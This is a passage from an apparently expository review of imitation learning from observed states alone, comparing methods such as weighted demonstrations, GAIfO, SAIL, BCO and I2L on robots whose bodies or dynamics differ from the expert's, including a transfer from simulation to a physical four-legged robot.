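cut off at 0 and 1, where e_low and e_high are adjustable thresholds.

Early in training, the robot has done very little, so even easy movements look impossible. The weights change as it gains experience. In one test, the average weight of the possible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 iterations to 0.92 after 3,000, while the average for the impossible ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.14.

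That test resembles the corridor. A point had to travel 8 metres, and half of its 20 demonstrations were faster than its speed limit. The weighted method reached the goal in 90 per cent of trials and ordinary GAIfO in 15 per cent. Exceeding the speed limit ended the episode, so copying the fast demonstrations was heavily penalised. In a second test, only two of five demonstrated paths were possible, and the weighted method succeeded in 100 per cent of trials and GAIfO in 50 per cent. Both tests included some demonstrations that the learner could follow. If every demonstration were too fast, as in the corridor, choosing among them wouldn't solve the problem.

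Takebayashi and colleagues then recorded people reaching for an object with a hand-held device, and trained a simulated four-legged robot with a gripper to pick the object up. The 30 recordings deliberately included fast reaches and steep tilts. They matched the human hand to the robot using a few quantities that both have, such as position, tilt and whether the gripper is open. With the object in a random position, the weighted method succeeded 86 per cent of the time, GAIfO 35 per cent, and a variant that weights demonstrations by their apparent quality 26 per cent. That variant often tilted the robot so far that its gripper hit the ground.

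### Does leaving out the actions produce the transfer?

The learner can't use the expert's actions when their bodies have different controls, as with the point and the Ant. Leaving the actions out is optional if the controls are the same, and it doesn't seem to be the main reason some methods transfer.

A fairly direct comparison on SAIL's heavy Ant shows that leaving out the expert's actions didn't help by itself. Ordinary BC, which copied the expert's commands, scored 551. A version of SAIL with a plain network as its predictor scored 359 before any practice on the imitation task. That version is close to BCO, because it uses no expert actions and infers its own. With a variational autoencoder as the predictor, SAIL scored 1,219 before practice and 5,208 after. The benefit of practice also depended on a good predictor, since the plain-network version fell to −62 after practice.

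The advisor experiments support the same conclusion. The advisor's actions suit the learner's body and don't come from the expert, but the advisor trains only on the expert's states. On Walker2d with extra friction, the advisor scored 0.14 when it controlled the robot itself, while the learner that practised matching it scored 0.78. On HalfCheetah with double mass, they scored 0.19 and 0.57.

BCO's low scores are weaker evidence because, in the I2L experiments, it failed on three of the four bodies even when the dynamics were the same. Its failures under mismatch may therefore come from cloning errors or a poor inverse model. On Ant with double mass, however, its 0.73 was the best score of any imitation method.

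GAIfO and I2L both ignore the expert's actions, but I2L scored more than twice as high as GAIfO on HalfCheetah and Ant at half gravity. I2L and AILO do include actions in the comparison, but they use the learner's own. DYNAIL uses the expert's actions and also outperformed GAIfO. I2L, AILO and DYNAIL each adapt the training signal to what the learner's body can do. The robust version of GAIfO, which trains with an opponent, also uses states alone, but it prepares the policy for a change instead of letting it practise afterwards.

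A recording of states contains no commands, so a state-only learner needs experience with its own body, from practice or stored data. None of these experiments transferred a finished low-level policy to a new body without such experience. XIRL comes closest to instant transfer, but it transfers a reward, and the learner still has to train on that reward in the new body.

Takebayashi and colleagues did test frozen policies on the four-legged robot, transferring them from simulation to the physical machine. Each method had 10 trials at each of three fixed object positions and 10 with random positions. The weighted method succeeded in 30 of the 40 trials (75 per cent) and GAIfO in 6 (15 per cent). In simulation, their average success rates had been 86 and 38 per cent, so the weighted method also retained a larger share of its success. The policy issued only broad commands for speed, turning,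 tilt and the gripper, while a separate controller, trained beforehand, moved the legs. The imitation policy therefore never had to learn how to make this particular body walk.
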